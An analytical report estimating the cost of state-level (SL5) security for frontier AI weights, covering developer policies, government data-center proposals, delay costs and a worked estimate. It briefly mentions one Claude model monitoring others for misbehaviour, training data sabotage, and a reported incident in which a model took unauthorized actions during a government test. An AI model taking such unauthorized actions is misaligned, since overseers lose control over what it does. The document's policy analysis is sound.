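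Monitoring by AI also adds to the compute bill. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a system in which one Claude model checks the actions of other Claude models that write code for the company. For more than 90 percent of employees, the system checked at least a tenth of the code edits and commands. It looks for misbehaving AI, but Anthropic plans to use similar monitoring to detect theft and malicious employees. As AI does more of this work, the number of security employees will become a poorer measure of the cost of security.

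### What replaced the staffing figure

Anthropic, which had found fixed lists of controls too rigid, rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has no staffing percentage. The policy now describes what a developer should be able to show about its models' safety, but does not specify how many people or which controls that takes.

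In its new policy, Anthropic recommends state-level security for the whole industry once models can automate the work of large research teams. The recommended level is "roughly in line with RAND SL4", one level below SL5.

Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused to add protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In this argument, delay matters more than the price of walls or guards. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, enough to pay for the hypothetical $1 billion-a-year program for more than a century. But Anthropic can't immediately buy chips with the right protections or hire enough vetted staff, even with that much money.

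The policy does commit Anthropic to some research on the problem. In February 2026, the company acknowledged that defending against states would take more investment than it had made so far, but it gave no amount. It then chose two "moonshot" projects: a small prototype of how its research would work under extreme security, and a way to verify that an AI output came from a particular set of weights. It also considered studying whether confidential computing could protect a model throughout its development, but did not choose that project.

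The first project could have produced the most useful developer estimate so far. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it was to include an inventory of the necessary components and a "preliminary analysis of costs and timelines". Anthropic moved the deadline from May 15 to September 30 so that the people involved could work on more immediate security improvements.

In an October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had completed the inventory and built prototype environments to measure how much extreme security would reduce productivity. It gave no figure for that reduction or for the cost of the components. The company shares an unredacted roadmap with its employees, so it may have unpublished estimates. Any such estimates might leave out much of the building cost, because the prototype work did not focus on physical security.

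The productivity loss could easily cost more than the security team. If extreme security made all of Anthropic's employees 10 percent less productive, the company would lose $680 million worth of work a year at current pay. That equals the cost of having 10 percent of its staff work on security. If the restrictions affected only half the staff, measured by pay, the loss would be $340 million. Neither amount includes the cost of chips sitting idle while researchers wait for approvals.

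In May, Anthropic was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October, it planned to put some systems that run finished models into isolated environments "in the near future". These positions are compatible because isolation is more practical for systems that only run finished models, as RAND's 2026 study also suggests.

The October update also added goals for the physical security of data centers and the security of the underlying computing platform, because Anthropic is building more of its own sites. Anthropic will pay directly for security that it now pays for through rent, so its security budget could rise even if its models are no better protected.

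Anthropic offers versions of Claude for national security work on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a clearance and an approved network. As of February 2026, the most capable of these versions was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best at the time. A developer can therefore serve a model from a classified site, but Opus 4.6 also ran on ordinary commercial clouds, which a thief would presumably target instead because they are easier to breach.

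### Larger totals that cover more than model weights

Bigger technology companies have announced much larger security figures, but these cover far more than AI models. Microsoft reported in September 2024 that it had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on its Secure Future Initiative, a program it began after hackers linked to China broke into government email accounts that it hosted. That was equivalent to roughly 15 percent of its workforce of about 228,000, well above Anthropic's range. The work covered Microsoft's cloud, its internal network and the products it sells, and the company would have needed much of it even without AI models to protect.

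Spending pledges are similarly broad. At a White House meeting in August 2021, Microsoft pledged $20 billion for cybersecurity over five years, or $4 billion a year, and Google pledged $10 billion over the same period, or $2 billion a year. Microsoft's pledge included security products for customers, and Google's included work on open-source software. Both companies made their pledges more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, so the sums can't be estimates of what it costs to protect a frontier model.

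Spending reported as "security" can also include content moderation. Facebook, now Meta, said in 2021 that 40,000 people worked on "safety and security" and that it had spent more than $13 billion on the area since 2016. Those totals included the moderators who review users' posts, whose work does not prevent foreign intelligence services from copying files.

Anthropic's safeguards raise the same problem on a smaller scale. ASL-3 includes a separate deployment standard, under which AI classifiers check requests and answers for help with biological weapons. In 2025, Anthropic expected the classifiers to add a "moderate" amount of computing. This computing adds to the cost of ASL-3, but it is used to stop customers from misusing the model, not to protect the weights.

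A more useful disclosure would separate the protection of weights from customer security and content moderation, and would list the costs of staff, equipment, buildings and lost computing separately. Regulation may not lead developers to publish these figures. In its June 2026 proposals for governments, Anthropic (2026) recommends requiring large developers to maintain a security program "scaled to the consequences of compromise", but proposes no minimum budget or staffing level. Developers would describe the program publicly in general terms and give a government agency detailed documentation on request. The agency might therefore learn what the protection costs without the figure becoming public.

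## Government-built secure data centers and national AI projects

Developers may not have to pay the whole cost of defense-grade security themselves. Several proposals would have the US government build protected data centers or pay to secure private ones. The most specific figure in these proposals, "tens of billions" of dollars, is probably the full cost of the sites, and most of that money would go toward ordinary buildings and chips. Treating it as the cost of security would overstate that cost many times over.

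### A national sprint toward SL5

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program that White House offices would coordinate over two to three years. The proposal is part of the Launch Sequence, a collection of policy ideas from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. Like the SL5 Task Force, Nevo wants the country to be able to switch to SL5 quickly, whether or not it does so right away.

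The construction plan has three stages. In the first, the Departments of Defense and Energy and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would study whether an SL5 data center is feasible and whether existing buildings could be converted. In the second, Defense or Energy would set up small pilot sites that run finished models but do no large-scale training. These would serve government customers and train staff. A developer could also move a model there if it was found to be dangerous only after training. The third stage is to build full-scale SL5 sites, and the "tens of billions" applies to this stage. The government would own the sites, and private partners would help run them, as they do at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

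Nevo gives no price for the first two stages, but at the $38 billion per gigawatt in Epoch AI's model, an ordinary 10-megawatt site would cost about $380 million. Even if security doubled that, a 10-megawatt pilot would cost 2 percent as much as an ordinary one-gigawatt site. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, suggest starting even smaller, with one AI chip or a group of eight on a simulated network. Eight chips would cost about $1 million at Foxconn's prices.

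Small pilots could test designs cheaply, but security's share of their cost would be a poor guide to its share at a large site, because fixed costs make up more of a small site's budget.

### What "tens of billions" would buy

Nevo doesn't specify whether the money would pay for the chips, how many SL5 sites it would build or how large they would be. These details matter because an ordinary one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion in Epoch AI's model and up to $47 billion at Foxconn's prices for newer chips.

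The table shows how much of an example $40 billion would be left for security under five readings. It uses Epoch AI's costs, including $12 billion per gigawatt for construction, and annualizes the cost of the added security using the 0.13 factor for buildings.

| What the $40 billion pays for | Ordinary cost included | Left for added security | Added security per year | Share of annual site cost |
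|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gigawatt, with chips | $38 billion | $2 billion | $0.26 billion | 3% |
| Three gigawatts, without chips | $36 billion | $4 billion | $0.52 billion | 2% |
| One gigawatt, without chips | $12 billion | $28 billion | $3.6 billion | 43% |
| Only the added security for five gigawatts | None | $40 billion | $5.2 billion | 12% |
| Only the added security for one gigawatt | None | $40 billion | $5.2 billion | 61% |

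The same sum can give an overhead share from 2 to 61 percent. If the security money were spent on hardware that wears out with the chips, the right factor would be 0.24 and each share would be nearly twice as high.

A total also can't reveal the security premium unless the capacity is known. If *T* is the total, *K* the ordinary capital cost per gigawatt and *p* the premium for security, then

capacity = *T* ÷ (*K* × (1 + *p*))

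If the total budget (*T*) is $40 billion and the cost per gigawatt before security (*K*) is $38 billion, the budget buys 1.0 gigawatt at a 5 percent security premium and 0.81 gigawatts at a 30 percent premium. Both sites would fit the description "tens of billions".

The low readings are more plausible. Nevo describes building whole facilities and lists chipmakers among the partners, so the sum may well include chips. The 43 percent reading would make the buildings more than three times as expensive as ordinary ones, and the 61 percent reading would make them more than four times as expensive. Even the NSA's classified center at Fort Meade cost only about twice as much per megawatt as a modern AI data center.

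The $40 billion is a one-time purchase and probably pays mostly for ordinary chips and buildings. Although it is close to Anthropic's compute bill of $39.5 billion a year, it does not show that SL5 would double the cost of computing.

The sum is also too small to keep a site at the frontier for long. Computing equipment costs about $26 billion per gigawatt, based on Epoch AI's figures. Replacing it every five years would cost $5.2 billion a year on average, so a government that owned the chips would need a permanent budget for them.

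Announced prices for ordinary sites have the same ambiguity. *Compute in America*, IFP's 2024 series on AI infrastructure, cites a reported $100 billion Microsoft and OpenAI plan for a supercomputer of up to 5 gigawatts ($20 billion per gigawatt) and a proposed $50 billion campus in Brazil of up to 4.7 gigawatts ($10.6 billion per gigawatt). The Brazilian price is close to Epoch AI's figure for construction alone, so it probably leaves out the chips.

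### National AI projects

Other writers propose much larger government roles. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that private companies could not keep out a determined state without government help. He wanted isolated data centers guarded like the most secure military bases, new protections in the chips, and regular break-in tests by the NSA or a similar agency. Staff would need security clearances and be constantly monitored, and all research staff would work in SCIFs.

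Aschenbrenner's chapter on security doesn't estimate the cost of any of this, but he wanted the computers that serve models to have the same protection as those that train them, which would raise the cost. In the SL5 draft's terms, nearly all of a developer's computing would then be in weight enclaves. In the earlier illustration, that change raised the scaling cost from 2.3 to 6 percent.

He also addressed the objection that strict security slows research. He argued that a 10 percent slowdown might hurt one developer against its competitors, but that the country would be better off if every developer accepted it, because it is better to move at 90 percent of the current pace and keep the secrets than to move at full speed and have everything stolen. The 10 percent figure is an illustration, not an estimate. The argument is weaker if thieves would get only some of the secrets without strict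 security, or if the security failed to stop them.

Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists about how a government-backed project to build superintelligence might work. They start from the $300 billion that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025, which they put at almost 20 percent of US federal discretionary spending. They expect that adding security, oversight and research on controlling the AI would make the project cost "significantly more than that per year".

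This figure is a total for most of an industry, and Harris and Harris don't say how much of it is security. If the whole project cost $330 billion, security would add 10 percent to the $300 billion of ordinary spending, and at $390 billion it would add 30 percent. The $300 billion also includes ordinary cloud computing and sites that serve everyday customers, which might never need SL5.

Capital spending on data centers has also grown quickly. Some analysts expect the largest cloud companies' capital spending to pass $1 trillion by 2027, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). If all security costs scaled with spending, a 10 percent addition would rise from $30 billion a year to $100 billion. Some of those costs are fixed, so the actual increase should be smaller.

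Harris and Harris doubt that the government could pay for everything. They suggest that investors keep funding chips and models in return for a share of the profits, while the government pays for security, control and oversight. The government's bill, minus the money for control and oversight, would then be close to a direct measure of the security overhead. Harris and Harris would also consider tax breaks for the investors, a public cost that would not appear in any security budget.

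### Federal programs and legislation in 2026

The federal programs furthest along offer land rather than money. In April 2025, the Energy Department identified 16 federal sites that could host AI data centers, and it later invited private developers to four of them. One is the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). In July 2026, NNSA chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease there, though the selection is not a final award. The one-gigawatt data center would have about two gigawatts of its own power, first from natural gas and later from nuclear reactors (NNSA, 2026).

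The Energy Department expects private companies to pay. At Idaho National Laboratory, it wants projects "solely funded by the applicants", who would build, run and eventually dismantle them. It set the same funding condition at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. NNSA announced neither a price nor a security level for Savannah River, but an ordinary data center of that size would cost $38 billion to $47 billion, excluding its power plants. Private investors may therefore spend as much on one site as Nevo's program would need, without having to meet SL5.

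Federal land might already have fences and guards that a developer could share. This would save little, because guards account for an estimated 0.2 percent of the annual cost of a one-gigawatt site. Faster approval and access to power are probably worth more.

According to Lawfare, Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense law also calls for cyber and physical security standards for AI used by the Defense Department, and these will become requirements in the relevant procurement contracts. Contractors would pay for the security first and then try to recover the cost in their prices. Whether that security approaches SL5 depends on the standards.

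House members proposed going further in the fiscal 2027 defense bill. The *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Houchin, 2026) would have the Defense Department build and test prototypes of data centers that can resist attacks by states, including clusters that only run finished models. The department would also have to produce plans, budgets and cost estimates for building or converting such sites, brief Congress within 180 days and report within a year. A public version of that report could provide the missing itemized estimate, although the amendment doesn't require one.

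Harrigan (2026), in another *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, asked the department to assess a centralized, highly secure project to develop artificial general intelligence, including the people and resources it would need. Neither amendment includes a dollar figure, and House members offer many amendments that never enter the bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

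| Proposal or program | Sum | What it buys | Who pays | Are chips included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Sequence (IFP) | "Tens of billions" | Full-scale SL5 sites | Government, perhaps with private partners | Not stated |
| Harris and Harris | More than $300 billion a year | An entire national AI project | Government for security, control and oversight; investors for the rest | Yes, within infrastructure spending |
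| *Situational Awareness* | None | Isolated sites, clearances, protected chips | Not stated, but government must help | No price given |
| Energy Department leases | None | Data centers and power plants on federal land | Private applicants | Presumably, at the applicants' expense |
| Section 1513 | None | Security standards for contractors | Contractors, then government through prices | Not applicable |
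| Houchin | None | Prototypes, tests and cost estimates | Defense Department | Not stated |
| Harrigan | None | A study of a national project | Defense Department | Not applicable |

The federal government could afford the Launch Sequence sites if Congress made them a priority. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, recommends about $1.07 trillion for the year. A $40 billion program would be 3.7 percent of that, or less than 1 percent a year if Congress spread the spending over four years. Military construction and nuclear weapons programs have their own spending bills, so the money might not come from this one.

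### How government could lower the cost

When the government pays for a developer's guards or shielding, the developer's overhead falls but the total cost stays the same. The total falls only if the government can do the work more cheaply than developers could, or does once what several developers would otherwise each do.

Research is the clearest case in which government could save developers money. Nevo proposes public funding for tamper-resistant chips, methods of proving that software is free of certain flaws, and maps of the hardware supply chain. Government agencies would also share some protective technology they have so far kept to themselves. These are mostly fixed costs, so the saving depends on how many developers would otherwise pay them.

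Suppose four developers each face a fixed cost of $500 million a year and a scaling cost of 2 percent of compute, the illustrative values used earlier. If they instead share a single fixed cost equally, each pays $125 million of it a year.

| Annual compute spending | Overhead share if each pays alone | Overhead share if four developers share |
|---|---|---|
| $7 billion | 9.1% | 3.8% |
| $40 billion | 3.3% | 2.3% |

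The four together save $1.5 billion a year. Sharing helps the smaller developer most, but it doesn't reduce the scaling cost, which is most of the remaining cost for both the smaller and the larger developer. The example also assumes that all four would have bought SL5 on their own. Nevo argues that they wouldn't, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind competitors if it alone invests heavily in security. If he is right, a public program might raise total spending on security, because it would protect more developers.

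Government intelligence is harder to value. Harris and Harris argue that only the national security agencies, with help from industry experts, can estimate how dangerous eavesdropping on stray signals is. A developer with that knowledge could avoid buying unnecessary shielding, which would save up to $1.2 billion at a one-gigawatt site by the earlier estimate. But Harris and Harris suspect that outsiders underestimate the threat, so better intelligence could just as easily lead developers to buy more shielding.

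Companies can't buy some security services at any price. Nevo wants quarterly break-in exercises led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA, which can use techniques that commercial testers can't. The government could also search its own files when vetting staff, and Aschenbrenner noted that it can threaten leakers with prison. Brookings lists air defense and underground construction among the available but costly ways to harden a site. A developer could pay for the construction but would need the government to provide air defense.

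Developers that might someday need SL5 could share one protected emergency facility instead of each building their own. The saving would disappear if several needed it at once, or if its chips couldn't run their latest models. A pilot that only runs finished models also couldn't take over an unfinished training run.

The government can also remove obstacles it created. Harris and Harris estimate that new gas plants large enough for AI sites take five to seven years but could be ready in just over two without permitting delays and supply shortages. IFP suggested "special compute zones" where developers who meet minimum security requirements would get faster permits and sometimes shared financing. This would give developers a commercial reason to pay for the security themselves.

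### How public construction and clearance rules could raise it

Most of the energy, defense and national security experts Harris and Harris interviewed, including some inside government, thought the government would be bad at running an AI project day to day. AI companies can commit money and people faster than federal agencies can. Harris and Harris therefore want the government to supervise the project and closely monitor its security, while private companies do the technical work.

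Annual budgets are a particular problem for a site whose equipment ages quickly. Money that an agency doesn't spend by the end of the year usually expires, and Congress often extends the old budget temporarily instead of passing a new one. A delayed budget could leave a finished hall without chips. Harris and Harris recommend funding that never expires, but note that Congress seldom grants it because doing so gives up some control.

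Clearance rules would limit the choice of staff. US security clearances normally require citizenship, and many researchers at US AI companies are foreign nationals. A project that required clearances for everyone might lose some of the people best able to use the chips, and the construction budget would not reflect that loss.

Rules about where parts come from could be even more expensive, because computing equipment accounts for most of a site's cost. Harris and Harris expect SL5 to require American-made or highly trusted components, but when they wrote, almost all packaging of AI chips (the step that joins processors and memory) took place in Taiwan. If such rules raised the price of servers and networks by 10 percent, a one-gigawatt site would cost $600 million to $720 million more a year, an increase of 7 to 8.5 percent, compared with 3.7 percent in the lower estimate for hardening its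 buildings.

This conflict has already arisen on a small scale over the House version of the 2027 defense bill. The bill would ban certain foreign-made circuit boards, chips and other parts from commercial data centers on leased military land, according to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026). The Army warned that the ban could jeopardize more than $1.3 billion of planned private investment. That figure is the value of the projects at risk, not the added cost of compliant parts, and the Army has an interest in keeping its tenants. The House defense spending bill also calls for scrutiny of data centers proposed for military bases (Picon, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, 2026).

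Experts also disagree about whether the government would have to build new data centers. Nevo and Houchin would both examine converting existing buildings, but several specialists told Harris and Harris that going from SL4 to SL5 would almost certainly require entirely new data centers. If the specialists are right, a developer that needed SL5 would have to pay for a second building, at about $12 billion per gigawatt before any hardening, though it could still use the first for unprotected work.

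Higher costs from public construction could cancel the savings from sharing. In the four-developer example, sharing saves each developer $375 million a year, which at the 0.13 factor would pay for $2.9 billion of long-lived construction. If a developer paid for its own one-gigawatt site, the saving would be gone if government building rules raised the $12 billion construction cost by more than 24 percent. For a developer with four gigawatts, a 6 percent increase would be enough. Large developers in particular would do better if the government paid for the shared research and left the construction to them.

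## What it costs when chips start late or stand idle

Security can also cause delays. Shielding that fails its first test may postpone a site's opening, which happens once per building and delays the use of every chip in it. Once the site is running, researchers may have to wait for permission before they start an experiment. These waits continue for as long as the rules apply and mainly affect the chips that a developer uses for research.

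The cost of opening a data center late is fairly easy to estimate, and at least one detailed public model exists. Slower research could cost much more, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of that cost.

### A late opening at a 100-megawatt site

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data center. In the model, a large US cloud company owns the site, pays for it out of its own earnings, and equips it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, the same equipment as in Epoch AI's model. The site's life-cycle value, which is its future income minus its costs, with later years counting for less, is about $10 billion. A one-year delay lowers that value by more than 5 percent, which is more than the $441 million lost if electricity prices double.

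| Delay | Loss of life-cycle value | Loss per month of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | $59 million |
| 6 months | $353 million | $59 million |
| 1 year | $543 million | $45 million |
| 1.5 years | $877 million | $49 million |

Most of the loss comes from receiving income later. The model discounts future income by 6 percent a year after inflation, so $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth about $570 million less. The table's $543 million is so close to this figure that the modeled delay must push back nearly the whole project, including the chip purchase.

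Short delays look more expensive per month than long ones because the model discounts in whole years. A three-month delay pushes income back but can leave the chip purchase in the same year. A longer delay also moves the purchase to a later year, which lowers its discounted cost. With smooth discounting, a three-month delay would cost about $145 million instead of $178 million.

The result depends heavily on what the chips earn. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that each chip rents for $10 an hour when new and is in use 70 percent of the time. The rent then falls as better chips appear, and after four years the owner buys a new generation that earns about as much as the last. They value the site after twelve years at eight times its average annual operating earnings. In May 2026, the lowest advertised price for renting a GB200 chip by the hour was $10.50, though customers who sign long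 contracts pay less. By Epoch AI's figures, the chip costs its owner a little under $2 an hour. In the model, 5 percent more revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5 percent. If the same ratio holds for decreases, a rental price 20 percent lower would cut the site's value by about a third and also reduce the cost of a delay.

### Whether the model fits a frontier site

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate losses for a 100-megawatt site, which is no longer large enough for frontier training, but they expect a similar result at one gigawatt. Most costs grow in proportion to the computing equipment, so it is reasonable to multiply their estimates by ten for a site of that size.

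The timing of chip deliveries matters more. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a developer that learns of a delay early enough has little money tied up in them. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that longer-term contracts may fix delivery dates in advance, which could leave the chips sitting in a warehouse. Storage would use up the months when the chips could earn the most. The modeled site takes in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity with new chips, and this could fall to tens of millions before the owner replaces them. Nvidia also plans to release new chips every year instead of every two, which may make the old ones lose value faster.

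The model also leaves out how a late opening affects a developer's own research. A cloud company whose data center opens three months late loses rent, but a developer may also finish its next AI model later and lose customers to a competitor. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe this effect but don't quantify it, so their figures are probably too low for a frontier developer.

Security work delays a site only if it finishes after everything else. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a US site takes about 30 months to begin operating if it waits for a grid connection, and about 18 months if it generates its own power at first. Three extra months of shielding and testing would cause almost no delay if the builders finished before the power arrived. A site with its own generators has less time to spare. Large sites also open in stages, over about a year in the model, so a developer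 could start using the first approved hall while testing continued in the others.

### The cost of a three-month delay

Suppose that security construction does hold up a one-gigawatt site by three months. In Epoch AI's model, such a site has $12 billion of construction and about $26 billion of computing equipment. If the chips arrive late too, only the building waits, and the direct cost is the interest on it:

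$12 billion × 8% × ¼ year = $240 million

If the chips have already arrived, the owner also loses a quarter of a year of their useful life. With the recovery factor of 0.24 for servers, that costs

$26 billion × 0.24 × ¼ year ≈ $1.6 billion

and the total is about $1.8 billion. The equipment for a site with Vera Rubin chips costs around $32 billion, so three idle months would waste $1.9 billion of it.

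A developer that can't wait might rent chips in the meantime. At $10 an hour and the same 70 percent use, renting a gigawatt of computing for three months would cost nearly $6 billion. This may be an extreme case, but Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026.

A late opening happens once, so the table spreads each loss over the life of the building with the 0.13 factor.

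| During the three months | One-time loss | Per year | Share of $8.5 billion annual site cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building waits and the chips arrive late too | $0.24 billion | $31 million | 0.4% |
| Carnegie model, multiplied by ten | $1.8 billion | $230 million | 2.7% |
| The building and the chips wait | $1.8 billion | $234 million | 2.8% |
| The chips wait and the developer rents others | $6 billion | $780 million | 9% |

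The second and third rows match by coincidence. The Carnegie figure is profit lost after postponing the chip purchase, and the other figure is money wasted on chips that aged while idle. Adding the two would count part of the loss twice.

The lower estimate for hardening the same site's buildings was 3.7 percent. Three months of delay could cost nearly as much as the hardening that caused it, or about a tenth as much if the developer can reschedule its chip deliveries. Ordering chips to arrive after the shielding has passed its tests may be one of the cheapest ways to save money.

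### How waiting researchers waste computing

Research can slow down without leaving chips idle. But if a researcher reserves 1,000 chips and then waits eight hours for someone to approve the experiment, the developer wastes 8,000 chip-hours, or $20,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. A thousand such waits a month would cost $240 million a year, or 0.6 percent of Anthropic's compute bill at its third-quarter rate. The developer can avoid this waste by assigning chips only after approval, so that other experiments can use them in the meantime.

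But the research still takes longer, and the developer keeps paying for its chips. In the worst case, the chips produce nothing extra in the added time, and the extra computing follows the same formula as a loss of throughput on protected chips.

Downing estimated that roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's compute bill went to research and training in the first half. If the share was about the same in the third quarter, research and training were costing about $26 billion a year.

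| Loss of research speed | Extra research computing | Cost per year | Share of all compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | $2.9 billion | 7% |
| 25% | 33% | $8.8 billion | 22% |
| 50% | 100% | $26 billion | 67% |

These are upper limits, and the true cost may be far lower if the chips stay busy with useful work. Still, a 10 percent slowdown could cost more than four times the $680 million that Anthropic would lose if its staff became 10 percent less productive.

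### Brundage's case for protecting only the weights

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues that strong security is costly mainly because it delays research and products, and "not so much in terms of direct costs" such as staff and equipment. Limiting who can use the weights reduces the number of employees who can contribute to the work, and dividing up information about a company's models and methods means fewer people see each problem.

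He uses a hypothetical 50 percent slowdown as an example of something no company could accept while its closest competitor is only months behind. He expects most individual measures to have a much smaller effect, but thinks introducing them all at once would be very disruptive.

Brundage proposes protecting model weights but not most research ideas, which he suspects would cost too much to guard because people can pass them on in a sentence or two. Weights are far bulkier, and almost nobody needs to handle the files. Customers and most researchers only need to send the model inputs and read its outputs. Developers already let outsiders do this, and sometimes fine-tune a model, without giving them the weights. A data center could then keep the weights inside and closely monitor a few narrow connections to the outside.

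This would confine the slowdown to a small part of the research. If a tenth of research computing went to work that needs direct access, and that work ran at half speed, the upper limit in the table above would fall from 67 percent of compute spending to 6.7 percent. The SL5 draft protects research ideas as well as weights, so a developer that followed it would slow more of its research than Brundage recommends.

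He offers little evidence about costs. His examples of successful protection, nuclear weapons and the private keys that secure internet traffic, show that something valuable can be both guarded and usable. They don't show how protection would affect the pace of a research company, and he notes that developing AI takes more conversation and more open access than maintaining an old weapon. He also gives no figures for the direct costs. The estimates so far support him on staff, who would cost 0.9 to 1.7 percent of compute spending, but he doesn't count the throughput that protected chips lose, which could be a larger direct cost than the staff.

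### The case that strict security slows research a lot

Others who want strong security expect it to be much more disruptive, especially for research on making models safe. Much of that research consists of testing the newest models, trying different kinds of safety training and looking for ways around the monitoring. This work requires many people to have broad access to the models that a developer would restrict first.

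Researchers might need approval for each new experiment or tool, and an error in an automated security check could lock them out of their work. They would see fewer results from other teams and could talk to fewer colleagues. They might also be unable to use the newest model as an assistant until the company trusted it. This restriction matters more as models do more of the research.

The two sides disagree mainly about how many researchers need more than a model's ordinary outputs. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is a hard case for Brundage. If a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 two-byte numbers in each layer for every token, a complete record of its internal activity would take 2 megabytes per token. At RAND's suggested limit of 50 gigabytes a month, a whole site could export the records for 25,000 tokens, or about 19,000 words of text. Researchers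 would have to analyze the data inside the protected network, using only approved code if the data stayed in a weight enclave. They could do this, but it would slow down those who like to change their code every few minutes.

Protecting only the weights also leaves a model open to sabotage, such as harmful examples planted in its training data. AI research uses enormous amounts of outside data, so a developer guarding against sabotage would need more checks and wait longer than one guarding only against theft.

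This argument is a plausible list of obstacles based on how AI research works, but neither it nor Brundage's essay measures the slowdown. Anthropic hasn't published the results of its own prototype work. A useful test would have similar teams do the same work with and without the restrictions, and record both the time they took and the chip-hours they left unused.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

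Anthropic made such a trade in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches human intentions and values. Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay will be longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

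Six weeks of Anthropic's entire compute bill would be about $4.6 billion. The delay cost far less, because pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is only one use of the chips. A second stage, reinforcement learning, then teaches the model skills such as writing code and solving science problems (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic can continue that second stage on models it has already pretrained, and it continues to run smaller experiments and serve customers.

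Even the chips intended for the postponed run don't have to wait. If Anthropic had set aside 100,000 chips and left every one of them idle for six weeks, the waste at $2.50 an hour would be

100,000 chips × 1,008 hours × $2.50 ≈ $250 million

or 0.6 percent of a year's compute spending. If it gave them other work, the waste would be close to zero, though that work might be less valuable than the run it replaced. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post by StanislavKrym on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later training stages anyway. In that case the delay would have cost almost nothing.

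Staff may be a clearer expense. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. At Anthropic's average pay, 100 employees cost $128 million a year. Only some of them will work on security, and the security they build may fall well short of SL5, so neither this sum nor the delay shows what defense-grade protection would cost.

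*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. However, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which predicts that the pause will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The same forecasting model suggests that a 14-day wait before using each new AI model for AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, if developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

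Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei was describing Anthropic's position against its competitors, while Lifland was describing when particular capabilities would arrive. A model that comes out six weeks late can lose customers even if research has hardly slowed. Lifland's figure also comes from a simulation of future progress rather than records of Anthropic's chip use.

Anthropic spends about $108 million a day on computing, so the two to three days of lost progress he estimates would be worth roughly $220 million to $320 million, or less than 1 percent of its annual computing bill. This assumes a day of progress is worth a day of compute spending and ignores any commercial value of being first.

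Developers also lose training time when security and safety measures fail. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks that year and that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic stopped after two incidents, one of which involved a model taking unauthorized actions during a British government test. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost $84 million. If stronger isolation prevented a stoppage like that, the saving would reduce the security overhead.

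## A worked estimate for a one-gigawatt site

Giving every rack in a one-gigawatt AI data center SL5-style protection would add about 19 percent to the site's annual cost if each component takes its middle value. The estimate falls to 5 percent if every component takes its low value and rises to 71 percent if every component takes its high value. Most of the added cost comes from replacing the output that protected chips lose and paying for the hardened building.

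These totals are original arithmetic. The inputs come from construction budgets, chip tests and a developer's accounts, but several are guesses.

### The site and the method

This estimate uses the site in Epoch AI's model, which costs $8.5 billion a year. Its capital costs are $12 billion for construction and $26 billion for computing equipment. The site's half a million chips fill about 6,900 racks of 72 chips each. Two-thirds of the computing goes to research and training and one-third to serving customers, roughly the split Downing estimated for Anthropic.

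In the main case, every rack is in a weight enclave. The SL5 draft provides no way to serve the public from such an enclave, and in *Security*, Thiergart called it an open question whether inference could continue at SL5 at all. The estimate therefore prices the protections and assumes that the developer finds an acceptable way to send answers out.

If protection slows the chips, the developer buys more of them to keep the site's useful output the same, and the added chips need protection too. The total is

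overhead = *P* × (1 + *x*) + *x* × *C* + *O*

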